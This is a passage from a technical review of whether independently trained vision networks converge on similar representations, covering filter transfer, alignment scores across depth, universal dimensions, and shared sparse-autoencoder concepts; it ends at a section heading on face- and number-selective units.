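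The fact that spatial filters transfer successfully is therefore only weak evidence that they are universal, because random filters might have done nearly as well. The eight-filter study tested random filters only as replacements in trained networks, where nothing could adapt to them. A fairer control would be to train a ConvNeXt from scratch with frozen random filters. Gavrikov and Keuper found that random filters fall further behind learned ones as filter size increases, so the eight filters might have a real advantage over random ones at a width of seven pixels.

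Another result favours the eight filters. When Cazenavette and colleagues gave every input channel the same nine random filters instead of a different set for each, accuracy dropped sharply. A small shared set evidently works only if its filters are well chosen. Some spatial processing is also essential, since filters that passed each pixel through unchanged failed completely.

### How task-specific is the channel mixing?

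If the spatial filters carry little information about the task, the channel mixing must carry most of it. Babaiee and colleagues tested this by transferring the pointwise weights and retraining everything else. Accuracy usually fell, but it also fell in self-transfer on five of six datasets, for example from 87.6% to 63.6% on food. Separating weights that were trained together could cause this loss even if the pointwise weights were perfectly general, as in the middle layers of the 2014 network, so the experiment does not show that pointwise weights are specific to the task.

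Guth and Ménard avoided this problem by comparing the weights themselves. They trained VGG networks with ten fixed spatial filters (five of the shared patterns and their negatives), so training changed only the weights that mix channels. These weights can't be compared as they stand, because the channels are arranged differently in each network. In the toy example of networks A and B, whose activations differ by a 45-degree rotation, a later unit in A that takes input only from the vertical-stripe unit has weights (1, 0), while the equivalent unit in B has weights (0.71, −0.71). The researchers therefore found the rotation that best maps one network's activations onto the other's, and applied it to the weights of the next layer.

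They then compared the covariance matrices of the aligned weights, *C*₁ and *C*₂, after removing an estimate of the noise left over from random starting weights:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{\lVert C_1^{1/2}C_2^{1/2}\rVert_1}{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}C_1\,\operatorname{tr}C_2}}$$

The numerator is the sum of the singular values of the product, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The score is 1 for identical covariances and 0 for weights that vary along entirely different channels. If one layer's weights vary only along the first of two channels and another's vary equally along both, the score is 0.71. Guth and Ménard rescaled the score so that a random rotation is expected to give 0.

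Networks trained on different sets of natural images, including two sets of ImageNet classes with no overlap, had similar channel mixing well beyond the first few layers. The similarity gradually decreased towards the output. This fits the old account that features go from general to specific with depth, except that the change here is in how layers combine channels.

The labels affected channel mixing much more than they affected the spatial patterns. Networks trained on true and on random labels had a similarity score of only about 0.2, while two networks trained on different sets of random labels were highly similar up to the fifth layer. Channel mixing thus depends on whether there is anything meaningful to learn from the labels, even in layers where it hardly depends on which natural images the network saw. All of these comparisons used small VGG-type networks and images 32 pixels wide.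 The spatial filters were also fixed, so the convolutional layers could adapt to the task only through channel mixing. The experiment therefore can't show how much an ordinary network would adapt through each.

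## How much weaker is convergence in deep layers than in early ones?

Separately trained networks are most similar in their early layers. The size of the drop in deep layers depends on how similarity is measured. A rotation of one network's deep-layer activity still reproduces much of the other's, but individual units match poorly. Part of the decline in similarity with depth exists before training.

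### Three alignment scores

Suppose two networks process the same images. The matrices *X* and *Y* hold one layer's activations in each network, with a row for every image and a column for every unit. After subtracting each unit's mean, a program looks for the matrix *M* that brings *XM* as close as possible to *Y*:

$$\min_M \lVert Y - XM\rVert^2$$

The alignment score is the correlation between *XM* and *Y*. Three common scores differ only in which matrices *M* they allow. The difference shows up in the earlier toy networks A and B, whose stripe detectors differ by a 45-degree rotation, if we double the activations of A's vertical unit.

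| Score | Allowed mapping | What it ignores | Toy example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Any matrix | Rotation, stretching and shearing | 1 |
| Procrustes | Rotations and reflections | Rotation and reflection | 0.95 |
| Permutation | Reordering the units | The order of the units | 0.71 |

The linear score tests for a shared subspace. The Procrustes score tests for a shared pattern of similarities and can undo the rotation but not the doubling. The permutation score tests for one-to-one correspondence and can't undo either.

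### Unit matching in AlexNet

Li and colleagues were the first to systematically study how units match between networks. They removed AlexNet's division into two streams, then correlated the units of separately trained networks over all positions of the ImageNet validation images. For one pair of networks, they reported the share of units whose best match in the other network had a correlation of 0.5 or less.

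| Convolutional layer | Units with no match above 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 37% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 4 | 92% |
| 5 | 75% |

Matching units between networks becomes much harder with depth, though it gets slightly easier again in the fifth layer. Li and colleagues suggest this pattern is linked to the middle layers' difficulties in the transfer experiments. Using correlation as the measure seems to make little difference. When they used mutual information, which also detects nonlinear relationships, seven of the eight best pairs in the first layer stayed the same.

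Li and colleagues then predicted each unit in one network from a weighted sum of units in the other, with a penalty that pushed most weights to zero. An average of 4.7 units could predict a first-layer unit fairly well, and 2.5 were enough in the second layer. Many units with no one-to-one match therefore correspond to a small group of units in the other network. In the third to fifth layers, prediction was poor even without the penalty, with average errors of 0.43 to 0.48, compared with 0.17 in the first layer. They could not tell whether these layers really differed between the networks or the fitting had failed.

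### The decline in deeper networks

In *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025) applied all three scores to ResNet18, ResNet50, VGG16 and VGG19. They trained pairs of each network on ImageNet for 80 epochs (passes through the training set), changing only the random seed, and compared each convolutional layer with its counterpart. All three scores were highest in the earliest layers and gradually fell with depth. Networks trained on CIFAR-100 showed the same trend, as did a pair of ResNet50s trained with MoCo, a self-supervised method.

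The linear scores were only slightly higher than the Procrustes scores, so a rotation can align most of what a linear mapping can. This means the two networks share much of their pattern of similarities and not just a subspace. The permutation scores were clearly lower. In ResNet50 they ranged from 0.791 in the best-matched layer to 0.225 in the worst. Squaring these correlations gives the variance that matched units share, roughly 63% in the best layer and 5% in the worst.

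Kapoor and colleagues describe alignment in the deeper layers as still above 0.5. This can't apply to the permutation score, which fell below 0.3 in at least one layer of all four networks. Even with weak unit matching near the output, networks could still share semantic dimensions that no single unit carries. Weak matching is also consistent with the irregular distribution of Rosetta Neurons across depth, which includes mutual matches of any strength.

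The strength of the match between layers varies more than which layers match best. Even between a ResNet and a VGG, layers at similar relative depths tended to align best. This held for both the Procrustes score and soft matching, a version of the permutation score that allows a unit's weight to be split among several partners when the layers differ in width.

Kapoor and colleagues found a similar decline between people. In brain scans of four people who had viewed the same 1,000 photographs, alignment fell from V1 to the higher visual areas. Soft matching came close to the Procrustes score in the scans, unlike in the networks. But the scans measure small volumes of tissue that each contain many neurons, so this isn't a match between single cells.

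### Agreement before training

Pairs of untrained networks also align to some extent, especially in early layers. Training raised the mean Procrustes score by 145% in the first half of the network and by 494% in the second half. Untrained networks therefore scored about 41% as high as trained ones in the first half (1/2.45) and 17% as high in the second (1/5.94).

Deep layers start from a much lower base than early ones, so a larger proportional increase in their scores would not mean that training adds more convergence there. For example, if the trained scores were 0.80 in the first half and 0.55 in the second, and the untrained scores were 0.33 and 0.09, training would add almost the same amount to each half, 0.47 and 0.46. The gap between the halves would be 0.23 before training and 0.25 after it.

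In the first convolutional layers, training changed the Procrustes score little and sometimes lowered it. Kapoor and colleagues explain that these layers are nearly linear functions of the image even with random weights, so a simple mapping can align them. A high score in an early layer is therefore weak evidence that two networks have learned the same filters. The trained filters' stripes and preference for intermediate frequencies are better evidence.

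### Rotating the units

A permutation score also needs a baseline for chance matches. Kapoor and colleagues randomly rotated one network's activations and recalculated the score. The rotation preserves all distances between images, so any drop in the score must come from changing the unit axes.

| Network | Original scores, ImageNet | Rotated scores, ImageNet | Difference, ImageNet | Difference, CIFAR-100 |
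|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.202 to 0.721 | 0.154 to 0.581 | 10% to 202% | 6% to 51% |
| ResNet50 | 0.225 to 0.791 | 0.143 to 0.739 | 3% to 181% | −3% to 35% |
| VGG16 | 0.288 to 0.746 | 0.181 to 0.599 | 22% to 81% | 6% to 64% |
| VGG19 | 0.292 to 0.799 | 0.171 to 0.562 | 42% to 90% | 2% to 35% |

Each range runs from the lowest layer to the highest. Kapoor and colleagues call the differences drops, but the percentages must be relative to the rotated score, because a positive score can't drop by more than 100% and stay positive. A difference of 181% means the original score was 2.8 times the rotated one.

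Rotation lowered the score in nearly every layer, so separately trained convolutional networks share some axes. In the MoCo networks, the mean score fell by 15%. But the rotated scores are still substantial. At least one ResNet50 layer scored 0.739 even after rotation had thoroughly mixed its units. This may be because a few patterns, such as overall brightness, dominate some layers, so almost any mixture of units contains them. The gap between the original and rotated scores is therefore better evidence of shared axes than the original score alone.

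### Altered images

Kapoor and colleagues also tested the ImageNet networks on 17 sets of altered images from 16 broad classes, such as bears, boats and clocks. Some sets reduced objects to sketches, edges or silhouettes. Others changed the colours, contrast or orientation, removed fine or coarse detail, or added noise. Two sets combined the shape of one object with the texture of another.

Early layers aligned about as well on the altered images as on ordinary photographs, but deep layers aligned less well, which widened the gap between them. Deep layers also aligned better on the image sets that the networks classified more accurately. This relationship was minimal in early layers and strengthened with depth.

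Kapoor and colleagues suggest that early layers capture universal features and deep layers capture features specific to the task. Deep layers could also score lower simply because the altered images don't activate some of their features. A fur detector, for example, has little to respond to in a silhouette, so two networks could both have one and still show little correlation on silhouettes. Tests on altered images measure how far the agreement extends beyond the training data, but they can't distinguish a missing deep feature from an inactive one.

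### Does the task drive convergence?

Most of the final Procrustes alignment appeared within the first epoch, well before accuracy peaked. This was also true of the MoCo networks, and of comparisons between partly trained networks and a fully trained one. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that the alignment comes mainly from the statistics of the images, the architecture and the early dynamics of training, not from the final solution to the task.

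The timing rules out the explanation that networks converge only as they approach a good solution, but it doesn't separate the effect of the images from that of the labels. An ImageNet epoch contains 1.3 million labelled images, or about 5,000 weight updates at the batch size of 256 used for the MoCo networks. First-layer filters changed sharply over a similar number of updates in the experiments of Ricci and colleagues, so one epoch is long enough to learn a great deal from labels. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure when in the first epoch the alignment appears.

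The MoCo result shows that early layers can converge without labels. But MoCo networks are trained to recognise altered versions of the same photograph, so they do not learn from image statistics alone.

Random labels provide a better test, because they leave the images unchanged but make the task meaningless. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2020) showed mathematically that training on random labels aligns the principal components of a network's weights with those of the data. Networks trained this way later learned new tasks faster than networks trained from scratch, even after accounting for the size of the weights. Images can therefore shape the weights even when the labels carry no useful information.

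Guth and Ménard's comparisons showed that networks trained on random labels can converge with one another, but they don't converge on the channel mixing that true labels produce.

Kapoor and colleagues also cite *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training* (2020) in support of their view, but its experiment with random labels is evidence against that view. The study looked for small subnetworks that could be trained successfully on their own, which is easier if the full network is first trained normally for a short time. Training the full network on random labels for up to ten epochs gave no improvement over the untrained weights, and longer training began to reduce accuracy. This shows that exposure to the images was not enough in this case, but it does not prove that correct labels are necessary, because wrong labels may interfere with learning.

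To separate these causes, researchers could train networks for different tasks on the same photographs and compare them every few hundred training steps. If image statistics dominate, networks trained for different tasks should at first converge almost as closely as networks trained for the same task.

### The theory that hard tasks force similar solutions

*Contravariance Theory* gives the task a much larger role. It formalises the idea that a harder task has fewer solutions, so any two solutions must be more alike.

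Its first theorem explains how a shared subspace can force shared axes. Suppose that an affine map (a linear map plus a constant) relates two networks' values just before a ReLU, and another relates their values at the next layer. In network A, the next layer's response bends where the input to the vertical unit crosses zero, because ReLU is flat below zero and slopes above it. If the inputs to B's units are a 45-degree rotation of A's, B's response bends where the sum or difference of A's inputs crosses zero. An affine map can't move or remove a bend, so none could relate the next layers. Both affine maps can exist only if each of B's units is a multiple of one of A's.

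This applies only to units whose bend affects the next layer on the images in question. If solving the task to a given accuracy requires at least *m* such units in a layer of width *d*, then

$$\text{share of matched axes} \ge \frac{m}{d}$$

A task that requires 192 of 256 units would force at least 75% of the axes to match. A harder task requires more units, so it leaves fewer axes free to differ.

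The second theorem extends the agreement backwards through the network, which the paper calls zippering. If two networks have no redundant units and agree at a late layer *s*, then, except in rare special cases, they must also agree at the layers before it. When the agreement at *s* is only approximate, the share of axes in layer *r* that match with accuracy θ is at least

$$1-\frac{e^2\prod_{\ell=r}^{s-1}L_\ell^2}{(1-\theta)^2 d_r}$$

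Here *e* is the mismatch at layer *s*, *d*ᵣ is the width of layer *r*, and each *L* limits how much the mismatch can grow when traced back through one layer. If every *L* is 1.2 and the layers are equally wide, the subtracted term becomes 1.2²⁰ ≈ 38 times larger over ten layers. The lower bound on alignment then weakens towards the input, where the measured alignment is strongest. This is not a contradiction, because alignment can exceed the bound, but the theory does not explain why early layers agree most. Image statistics and near-linear early layers explain that more directly.

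Kapoor and colleagues regard alignment early in training as a challenge to the contravariance principle. The conflict is smaller than it seems, because the theorems describe what trained networks must share, not when they start to share it. Networks could learn similar features early because of the images and keep them because the task requires them.

The theory is harder to reconcile with alignment that stops rising while accuracy keeps improving, although Kapoor and colleagues warn that their scores may miss gradual changes. In support of the theory, *Contravariance Theory* cites a study of recurrent networks in which harder tasks made the learned dynamics more similar across seeds, even though the weights became more different. It is also unknown whether trained vision networks are close enough to having no redundant units, and the paper does not calculate the constants for any real architecture.

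### Class tokens and MLP neurons

Kapoor and colleagues trained several copies of the vision transformer ViT-B/16 and compared their class tokens at each layer. Alignment fell with depth, as in the convolutional networks. Unlike in those networks, rotating the activations did not lower the permutation score, so the class tokens showed no shared axes. Yet Dravid and colleagues found matching MLP neurons in independently trained vision transformers.

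The results are compatible because they concern different parts of the transformer. The class token is a vector in the residual stream, the running total that skip connections carry forward. An MLP block with input weights *W*, output weights *V* and activation function φ changes this vector **x** to

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + V\varphi(W\mathbf{x})$$

Now rotate the stream by a matrix *R*, and replace *W* with *WR*⁻¹ and *V* with *RV*. The hidden neurons compute

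$$\varphi(WR^{-1}R\mathbf{x}) = \varphi(W\mathbf{x})$$

exactly as before, and the output is *R***x**′, the old output rotated. The two versions have identical MLP neurons and do the same computation, but every coordinate of the class token can be different. The attention matrices can absorb the rotation in the same way.

*Contravariance Theory* uses this argument to explain the negative result. It derives shared axes for the MLP neurons but only a shared subspace for the residual stream. The symmetry is exact only in an idealised transformer, because real ones use layer normalisation, which subtracts the average of the coordinates, and most rotations change that average.

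ResNets also have skip connections, but a standard ResNet applies ReLU after adding the two paths together. ReLU acts on each unit of the sum separately, which can explain why ResNets share axes while transformers don't.

Kapoor and colleagues give a related explanation. ReLU outputs are never negative, and the only rotations or reflections that keep all such outputs nonnegative are those that reorder the units. Transformers usually use GELU, which allows small negative values. But GELU, like ReLU, acts on each neuron separately, so the MLP neurons still can't be rotated freely. Where the researchers measured probably matters more than whether the network used ReLU or GELU. The argument also explains only why one network's axes are special, not why two networks have the same ones.

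*On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* suggests that the residual stream may carry a basis from the early layers through the rest of the network, and describes freezing those layers as a way to enforce a consistent basis across networks. Independently trained transformers don't have early layers in common.

Results from language models suggest that "no shared axes" is slightly too strong. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) matched residual-stream coordinates between a small Pythia model and 12 other models. The average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference was small but positive for all 12 pairs. The best possible rotation gave a much higher correlation than the original axes, so most of the shared structure lies in other directions.

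*Contravariance Theory* does not predict even this weak preference. One possible cause is Adam, a common training method that scales each weight's update separately and so treats the coordinates individually. In Pythia, the preference was close to zero before training and grew most after about 60 billion tokens of text, but Kapoor and colleagues found that Procrustes alignment between Pythia models peaked at around 8 to 10 billion tokens. Shared geometry and shared axes can therefore develop at different times. A preference this small could be hard to detect in the 12 layers of ViT-B/16.

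No one has yet tested these explanations within one pair of vision transformers. Researchers could rotate the MLP neurons and the class tokens separately. If the explanations are correct, permutation alignment should drop clearly for the neurons and little or not at all for the class tokens.

### One position per activation map

For the convolutional networks, Kapoor and colleagues used only the centre position of each activation map. A layer with 256 channels and a 14-by-14 map has 50,176 activations per image, and fitting a mapping between all of them would take a very large amount of computation. Using only the centre position reduces the number to 256.

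This method underestimates the alignment between two networks if they detect the same feature at slightly different positions. Kapoor and colleagues point to earlier work in which the best spatial shift between layers was usually close to zero. They also repeated the analysis with random positions, and the trends with depth hardly changed, so the decline is not specific to the centre of the image, where photographers tend to place the main object.

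The activation at a single position depends on a few pixels in an early layer and on much of the photograph in a deep one. Comparing scores across layers therefore also compares how well networks agree on small patches with how well they agree on large scenes. Li and colleagues used every position and also found weaker matches in deeper layers, though matches partly recovered in the fifth.

Layer width also complicates the comparison. ResNet50's layers grow from 64 channels to 2,048, so a linear mapping between its widest layers has 1,024 times as many weights to estimate as one between its narrowest. With the same number of images, estimation error could lower the linear and Procrustes scores of deep layers even if their features were as similar as those in early layers.

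The scores may also depend on when researchers record the activations. *Contravariance Theory* describes a sawtooth pattern in networks similar to AlexNet. Linear predictions between differently seeded networks are close before each nonlinearity, become much worse after it, and recover at the next linear step. A depth curve measured after ReLU could therefore show weaker convergence than one measured just before it.

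## Do models share concepts that no single unit carries?

Two networks can share a feature without having matching units, because each may spread it over many units and mix it with different features. Suppose both networks spread a feature evenly over 16 units, each of which responds equally strongly to 15 unrelated features. If those 15 features differ between the networks, the correlation between a unit in one and a unit in the other is only 1/16, or about 0.06. The method behind Rosetta Neurons would probably miss the feature, even though a weighted sum of the 16 units could reproduce it exactly in both networks.

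Researchers look for such features by comparing dimensions, which are directions or patterns that many units can carry together. Three recent studies did this in different ways, and all found concepts that very different models share. How much sharing they found depends on the method, and one method favours sharing by design.

### Predicting one network from another

Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, tested whether the activations of other networks can predict a given dimension of one network's activations. They recorded only the maximum of each activation map, which discards position, for 72,128 photographs of everyday scenes from the COCO dataset. They then applied principal component analysis to each layer and counted each of the resulting uncorrelated directions as one dimension.

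They tested the dimensions on 872 other photographs. A linear regression used all the sampled layers of a second network to predict a dimension's activations, and its score *r* was the correlation between predicted and actual activations on photographs left out of the fit. With *m* other networks, the universality of dimension *d* is

$$U_d = \mathrm{median}(r_{d,1}, r_{d,2}, \dots, r_{d,m})$$

If four networks predict a dimension at 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1, its universality is the median, 0.75, so one poor predictor has little influence. Chen and Bonner calculated brain similarity in the same way, except that they predicted each dimension from brain scans of eight people who had viewed the 872 photographs and averaged the results across people.

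| What differs between the networks | Networks | Dimensions | Correlation between universality and brain similarity | Same correlation, controlling for rank by variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 20 | 36,596 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| Architecture | 19 | 149,743 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Training task | 9 | 43,132 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Starting weights, no training | 20 | 9,413 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

In all three sets of trained networks, most dimensions scored near 0 on universality, while a small subset scored close to 1. The brain scans also predicted this subset best. Very few dimensions were similar to the brain but specific to one network. The most universal dimensions tend to have high variance, but the last column shows that variance explains only part of the relationship between universality and similarity to the brain.

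The correlation is strongest in the untrained networks, so it alone is not evidence of learning. But in trained networks, brain similarity rises sharply among the most universal dimensions, while in untrained ones it rises slowly and stays much lower.

Some of the shared dimensions concern the content of a scene. Chen and Bonner found that the 100 most universal dimensions in the second-to-last layer of the networks trained on different tasks grouped photographs into clusters such as people, sports, animals and food. Similarities between photographs on these dimensions correlated at 0.37 with similarities between their captions, compared with 0.00 for the 100 least universal dimensions. In untrained networks, the most universal dimensions mainly reflected broad gradients of brightness, and the correlation was 0.05.

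Universality hardly changed with depth, although whole-layer alignment falls towards the output. The method may explain the difference, because the regression could use any sampled layer of the other network and a deep dimension did not need a counterpart at the same depth.

When Chen and Bonner reduced each trained network to its five or ten most universal dimensions, its similarity to the visual cortex did not fall, and on average rose slightly. Networks and brains may still share more than ten dimensions, because conventional similarity scores focus on the most prominent ones. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* found that people share information about natural scenes across nearly four orders of magnitude of dimensions, and that methods with this focus miss most of it.

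Universality also depends on which networks are compared. Chen and Bonner point out that if every network in a set learned to count red pixels, the count would score as universal. Most of their trained networks had learned from ImageNet photographs, but a preliminary comparison of networks trained on separate collections of objects, scenes, faces and places also found strongly shared dimensions.

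A principal component can mix several concepts, because the method requires all components to be at right angles and orders them by variance. Researchers still disagree about whether single neurons or dimensions of a whole population describe a network better, as Chen and Bonner (2026) note in *Learning dynamics reveal the natural basis of visual representation*.

### One dictionary for three models

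The directions in a sparse autoencoder do not have to be at right angles. Researchers usually train one autoencoder per network, but in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) trained one for three vision transformers at once. DINOv2 is self-supervised, SigLIP learned to match images with text, and the third, called ViT, learned to classify ImageNet photographs. The models share a dictionary of 6,144 concepts, each with its own direction in the last layer of every model.

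Each training step begins with a random choice of one model, *i*. An encoder for that model turns its activations *A* into a code:

$$Z = \mathrm{TopK}\left(W^{(i)}(A^{(i)} - b^{(i)})\right)$$

*W* and *b* are learned weights, and TopK keeps the *K* largest values for each image patch and sets the rest to zero. A separate decoder *D* for each model then tries to reconstruct that model's activations from this one code. The loss adds up the errors for all the models:

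$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{j}\lVert A^{(j)} - ZD^{(j)}\rVert$$

If the program selects ViT, for example, it computes the code from ViT's activations alone and uses it to reconstruct the activations of ViT, DINOv2 and SigLIP. The step adjusts only ViT's encoder and decoder.

On new images, a code from any one model explained some of the variance in each of the others, though less than in its own model. The concepts range from the colours yellow and blue to thin, wiry objects, bolts, open animal jaws and the faces of animals in a group. One concept covers a dog's face except for the eyes. The researchers also synthesised an image for the same concept in each model. Curves, crosses and keypads appeared in all three, but simple patterns appeared at a larger scale in DINOv2.

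To measure sharing, Thasarathan and colleagues counted how often each concept fired, meaning that its activation exceeded a threshold. If *p*ᵢ is the share of a concept's firings that occur in model *i*, its firing entropy over *M* models is

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}p_i\log p_i$$

A concept that fires 500 times in each of the three models has an entropy of 1. One that fires 500 times in two models and never in the third has an entropy of 0.63, and one that fires in a single model has an entropy of 0. More than 1,000 concepts had an entropy near 1. There was a second peak at about 0.6, as we would expect from concepts that fire mainly in two of the models. Few concepts had an entropy below 0.2.

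Two models can fire equally often on completely different patches, so the researchers also measured how often all three fired on the same patch. For roughly the 100 most important concepts, 50% to 80% of a model's firings matched firings in both other models. Across a larger set of concepts, the share was 34% for SigLIP, 33% for ViT and 27% for DINOv2.

A concept's number of joint firings correlated at 0.63 with its importance for reconstruction, and at 0.89 among concepts with at least 1,000 joint firings. Thasarathan and colleagues conclude that the most important concepts are also highly universal. But part of this correlation comes from how the two quantities are defined. Importance depends on a concept's average activation, and a concept that fires more often tends to have both a higher average and more joint firings.

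### Does joint training find shared concepts or impose them?

Thasarathan and colleagues write that their method "imposes concept alignment" during training. A concept lowers the loss most if it helps reconstruct the activations of all three models, so training favours shared concepts. The small number of single-model concepts in the dictionary is therefore poor evidence that the models themselves have few.

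Joint training could also merge different features. Suppose one model detects dog fur and another detects the outline of a dog's body. The two usually occur together in photographs, so a single entry could help reconstruct both. It would fire in both models and count as a shared dog concept, although the models detect different things.

Even with joint training, a code made from ViT's activations couldn't reconstruct DINOv2's activations on new images if ViT's contained no information about DINOv2's. Successful reconstruction is therefore good evidence that the models share information, but weaker evidence that they divide it into the same concepts.

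To get some indication of how much the joint training matters, the researchers trained a separate, ordinary autoencoder for each model and paired its directions one to one with those of the shared dictionary. They counted a pair as a match if its cosine similarity was above 0.5. Of the concepts, 38% matched for ViT, 26% for DINOv2 and 23% for SigLIP, compared with none for random vectors. Matches were more common among the concepts that most often fired together in all three models.

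Thasarathan and colleagues conclude that joint training can discover concepts that separate training misses. The unmatched concepts could equally be products of joint training. To decide between these explanations, we need to know how well two separately trained autoencoders for the same model agree, because their features can change from run to run. If they matched on only 40% of concepts, ViT's 38% would be about as high as possible, but if they matched on 90%, joint training would have shaped most of the shared dictionary. Applying the method to untrained networks would also show how many shared concepts it finds when the models have learned nothing.

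The method can also find concepts that the models don't share. Some fired only in DINOv2, including lines that converge towards a vanishing point, scenes viewed at an angle and the top faces of boxes. DINOv2 learns by comparing different crops of the same image, which may explain its sensitivity to viewpoint.

### Factoring the similarities of 162 models

*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* avoids joint training altogether. The researchers analysed 162 models separately and compared the results afterwards. They used 22,248 photographs from THINGS, a collection of object images, with 12 photographs from each of 1,854 categories. For each model, they took the activations **z** in the penultimate layer, just before the output, and calculated the similarity of every pair of images:

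$$S_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert \mathbf{z}_i-\mathbf{z}_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Identical activations give 1 and very different ones give nearly 0, with σ setting how quickly similarity falls with distance. The next step approximates this table with a smaller one, *W*, that has a row for each image and 50 columns:

$$S \approx WW^{T}, \qquad W \ge 0$$

Each column is a dimension, and its entries show how strongly each image belongs to it. Suppose two dimensions stand for "animal" and "red". A grey cat has the values (1, 0), a red car (0, 1) and a red parrot (0.71, 0.71). Multiplying two images' values on each dimension and adding the products gives their similarity, which is 0.71 between the parrot and each of the others, and 0 between the cat and the car. Because no value can be negative, one dimension cannot cancel the similarity that another adds, which tends to make the dimensions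 easier to interpret.

Each dimension is a list of values for the same images, so the researchers could compare dimensions across models. For each pair of models, they matched the 50 dimensions one to one and squared the cosine similarity of each match. They then shuffled the images to estimate the scores expected by chance, set anything below that level to zero and rescaled the rest. A dimension's universality is its average score over the other 161 models.

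Scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Even a perfectly shared dimension might not reach 1, because factoring the same model again from a different random start gives slightly different dimensions. The median agreement between such repeats was 0.84, and the top score is 64% of that. Retraining a model would probably introduce further differences, so the highest achievable score may be below 0.84.

One-to-one matching can also give a low score when two models divide the same information differently. If one model has a single dimension for animals and another divides it into two equal, non-overlapping parts, such as mammals and birds, the best match has a squared cosine of 0.5. With four equal parts, it is 0.25.

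| Dimensions from | Compared with | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Trained models | Other trained models | 0.196 |
| Untrained networks | Trained models | 0.047 |
| Image pixels | Trained models | 0.031 |
| Random noise | Trained models | 0.030 |
| Untrained networks | Other untrained networks | 0.223 |

Untrained networks agreed with one another slightly more than trained ones did, so architecture and image statistics alone can produce a lot of agreement, as they did in Chen and Bonner's study. But the untrained networks had little in common with the trained ones, so training replaces one set of shared dimensions with another.

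### What the shared dimensions represent

The researchers chose 1,059 representative dimensions and showed raters the 64 images with the highest values on each. Raters judged whether the images shared an object or concept (semantic), an appearance (visual), both (mixed) or neither. Among highly universal dimensions, 80% were semantic or mixed and only 4% had no clear meaning. Among the least universal, 78% had no clear meaning. The typical rater agreed with the majority label only about two-thirds of the time, so individual labels are uncertain.

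A check without human raters gave the same overall result. A dimension's universality correlated at 0.62 with how well a language model's representations of the category names could predict that dimension. Universality was unrelated to how well simple image statistics, such as colour and contrast, could predict the dimension.

As another check, each dimension's variance can be split into variance between the categories in THINGS and variance within them. A dimension varies only between categories if, for example, all photographs of dogs have one value and all photographs of cars have another. The share of variance between categories correlated at 0.63 with universality. In the most universal tenth of dimensions, about 78% of the variance was between categories, while in the least universal tenth, about 71% was within them. One caption in the revised version of *Characterizing universal object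 representations across vision models* describes both figures as within-category variance, but this must be a misprint, because the main text and the matching caption in the first version, from May 2026, give the 78% as between-category variance.

Model-specific dimensions account for about as much of a model's similarity structure as universal ones do. The researchers removed each dimension in turn and measured how much worse the remaining ones reproduced the model's similarities. The loss was almost unrelated to universality, with a typical correlation of 0.08 within a model. Thasarathan and colleagues found a strong link between universality and importance, but their dictionary was trained to favour shared concepts and their measure of importance depends on how often a concept fires.

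Models with more universal dimensions better predicted activity in the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, a late stage of visual processing (correlation 0.74). They also better predicted which of three objects people would pick as the odd one out (0.76). The link with people's choices may not depend entirely on learning, because it was similar among untrained networks (0.67). Those networks showed almost no such link with the macaque recordings (0.06).

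### Architecture, training data, objective and size

Across the whole collection, a model's universality was almost uncorrelated with its number of parameters (correlation 0.08) and its ImageNet accuracy (−0.04). Among 64 ImageNet classifiers, the differences in universality between convolutional networks, transformers and other designs were not statistically significant. Models trained on ImageNet-21k scored about the same as similar models trained on the smaller standard ImageNet, and seven CLIP models trained on different web collections had unusually similar scores.

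Several of these comparisons were too small to rule out an effect of design. Among ten self-supervised ResNet-50s, those trained to recognise altered versions of the same image scored higher than the others, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

The training task clearly mattered in one group of 25 ResNet-50s, which were trained on the same images for different tasks, such as removing noise, estimating depth or classifying objects. All had low universality, but those trained to classify objects or scenes scored highest. Very narrow training data also seems to matter. Among four models that differed only in their training images, one trained only on faces scored 0.056, while those trained on varied objects scored slightly above 0.10.

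### Agreement at earlier depths

The main analysis used only the penultimate layer, where networks have already combined edges into more complex features. So even if the most widely shared dimensions there represent objects, this need not contradict the strong agreement on edges and colours in early layers. In the revised version, the researchers repeated the analysis at three earlier depths, measured on a scale from 0 (the input) to 1 (the penultimate layer).

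| Relative depth | Average universality | Correlation of universality with semantic content | Correlation of universality with interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.377 | 0.26 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 0.349 | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| 0.9 | 0.243 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| 1 (penultimate layer) | 0.196 | 0.61 | 0.55 |

Average universality fell by almost half between the earliest depth and the penultimate layer, in line with the decline in whole-layer alignment. The averages are not strictly comparable, because each depth has its own set of dimensions to match. At every depth, the more universal dimensions were easier to interpret, but universality was much more weakly linked to semantic content in early layers. At a depth of 0.1, raters labelled only 3% of dimensions as semantic and another 14% as both semantic and visual.

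## Do face- and number-selective units arise without training on faces or numbers?

Training replaces most of the dimensions that untrained networks share, but some units that look high-level seem to arise without training. Researchers have claimed that units selective for faces or for the number of objects in an image arise in networks trained on another task, usually object classification. A separate claim is that these units arise in networks with random weights. If that is true, finding them in many trained networks is weak evidence that the networks learned the same thing.

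There is good evidence that both face- and number-selective units arise without training on faces or numbers, if "selective" means only a reliable difference in average response to controlled test images. It is less clear that the units detect faces or numbers as such. These studies count each position in a channel's activation map as a separate unit, so a layer with 768 channels and 7-by-7 maps has 37,632 units.

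### Number-selective units in an object classifier

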